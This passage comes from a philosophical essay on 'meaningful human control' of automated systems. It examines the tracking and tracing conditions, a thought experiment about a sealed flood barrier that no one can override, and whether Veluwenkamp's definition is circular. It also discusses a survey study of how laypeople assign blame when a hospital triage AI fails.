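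People can deal with such choices by adopting a more precise version of their standard or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang argues, by committing themselves to one option and so giving themselves a new reason for it. A machine could also decline to recommend anything when the reasons don't settle the choice. Kozlovski worries that such a machine would be of little use if these cases are common. But a machine that narrowed the choice to two patients and left the final decision to a doctor would still save her work. Alternatively, the hospital could choose the tie-breaking rule openly. It would then control the 30 decisions as a policy, even though no doctor makes them one by one.

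Tracing has a problem here too. Suppose a program recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear, and explains that bananas are creamy. That is a good reason to choose a banana, but it doesn't explain why the program preferred it to the pear, which is sweet. Kozlovski thinks such an explanation may be enough for blame, since it shows that the program didn't rely on a bad reason. But it isn't enough for a doctor who has to justify the choice to the family of the patient who didn't receive the organ, and it doesn't make the choice an expression of her own values. For both, she has to know what trade-off the designers built into the program and be prepared to defend it.

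### A machine that nobody can correct

A hypothetical flood barrier runs on software that weighs the safety of residents, the needs of shipping and the movements of fish in the way well-informed people would. Its builders sealed it, leaving no way to override or update it, and it has worked perfectly for twenty years. Nobody approves its actions or can stop them, but it tracks everyone's reasons, so it would be under human control if tracking were enough for control.

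Whether that sounds absurd depends on which reasons the barrier tracks. If it tracks the residents' motivating reasons, it will open at weekends if they come to want that, so they have some control over it even without a switch. If it tracks normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp recommends, it will open at weekends only if that is a good idea. The residents are then like children whose wise guardian looks after them well but doesn't do what they say. The word "human" in "meaningful human control" can describe either the considerations that guide a machine or the people in charge of it, and such a barrier is under human control only in the first sense.

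So tracking alone is too permissive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as two necessary conditions, and never say that the two together are sufficient. Adding tracing, as formally defined, would not always rule the barrier out. Suppose one of its engineers, now retired, still understands it thoroughly and knows that people will blame her if it fails. She meets both parts of the formal definition, but she can't do anything about the barrier. Only the later description of tracing rules this case out, because it adds a capacity condition, that someone must be capable of taking active steps.

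The engineer could hardly have known when she built the barrier that it would keep tracking people's reasons for twenty years. This counts against the objection that she controlled it then, as a gunner controls her shell.

Suppose the town cuts a hatch in the barrier's casing and installs an override, with trained staff who watch the water and know when to use the override. They never need to use it, so the barrier behaves as before. But people now control the barrier, just as Frankfurt's driver controls a car he never has to correct.

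### Whether the definition goes in a circle

Veluwenkamp says that a person has meaningful control of a system if she has the kind of control that makes her morally responsible for what it does. This may look circular, because her control is supposed to explain why she is responsible, yet control is defined as whatever makes her responsible.

A definition of this kind can still be useful as a first step, and it is circular only if we never go on to identify what it describes. Doctors knew that something in lemons prevented scurvy long before chemists identified it as vitamin C. Chemists could look for "whatever prevents scurvy", and once they had found it they could test for it without giving anyone scurvy. Likewise, we can look for "whatever makes a person responsible", and the conditions of understanding, timing and capacity are candidates. An investigator can establish what an operator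 knew, how many seconds she had and whether her brakes worked before forming any opinion about blame.

The tracing condition is more directly circular. It requires someone to understand that others may have *legitimate* moral reactions to her. But blaming her is legitimate only if she is responsible, and she is supposed to be responsible only if the system is under the right kind of control, which depends on tracing. We therefore can't tell whether she meets the condition until we know whether she is responsible, which is what we wanted to use the condition to find out.

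The easiest repair is to replace "legitimate moral reactions" with a condition we can check separately, such as whether she knows that preventing certain harms is her job and that she will have to explain herself if they occur. We can tell this from her contract, her training and what her colleagues told her. This condition still serves most of tracing's purpose, because the programmers who left everything to the commanders would still fail it.

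### How laypeople assign blame

Most of these arguments rely on judgements about who is in control or to blame, so it matters whether other people share them. *In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract from 2026, describes two online experiments with 780 participants. All of them read about a hospital AI system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The system misclassified one patient, who died as a result. Participants then rated how responsible four parties were: the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

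In the experiment, each of the 260 participants read one of three versions, in which the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Participants rated the system about the same in all three. Their ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were almost the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on it, but clearly different when she was out of it. The average difference was more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse, which is a very large effect, and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board.

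The other 520 participants read versions that also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. This made no detectable difference to how they rated the nurse or the system. When the system did not meet the conditions, participants put more of the blame on the IT staff and the board.

This shift in blame was much smaller than the effect of having a nurse in the loop, although it is described as "pronounced" in the abstract. After allowing for the other factors, tracking and tracing accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% in ratings of the board. The effect of the loop was 1.39 standard deviations, which corresponds to about a third of the variation, assuming two groups of equal size. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that participants cared far more about whether a nurse was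 involved than about how well the system had been designed.

### What such judgements can show

These results seem at first to support the in-the-loop view. People's judgements about the nurse depended heavily on her place in the chain and not noticeably on tracking or tracing. People also treated a nurse who had to approve each decision much like one who could step in, which matches that view.

However, the participants rated responsibility, not control. Someone might blame the nurse because she was on duty, because nurses are supposed to look after patients, or because she was the only person in the story near the man who died. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this tendency to blame the nearest human. If people are prone to it, their blame of the nurse illustrates it, and a definition of control based on that blame would repeat the mistake.

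A survey also can't settle what "meaningful human control" means, because people introduced the technical term for a purpose. We should judge a definition of the term by whether it picks out people who can prevent harm and can fairly be held responsible for it. Ordinary judgements are more relevant to the plain word "control", whose meaning depends on how people use it, but the experiments didn't cover that word.

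The results are more useful to lawmakers. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that if a rule assigns responsibility in ways that ordinary people find strange, they may see it as arbitrary or unfair and be less willing to comply with it. A law that held a hospital board liable because its system failed the tracking condition would somewhat match public opinion, but a law that excused the nurse for the same reason might not, and its supporters would have to explain it.

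Surveys could also test the four conditions more directly. Researchers could keep the nurse in the loop and vary whether she could see the patient's notes, whether she had ten seconds or ten minutes, and whether her override button worked. If participants stopped blaming her when she had no way of knowing about the mistake, that would be some evidence that they accept the understanding condition once someone points it out. If they still blamed her, researchers could ask why. A good answer might reveal a condition that philosophers have missed, but if participants could only repeat that she was there, we would have little reason to change the definition.
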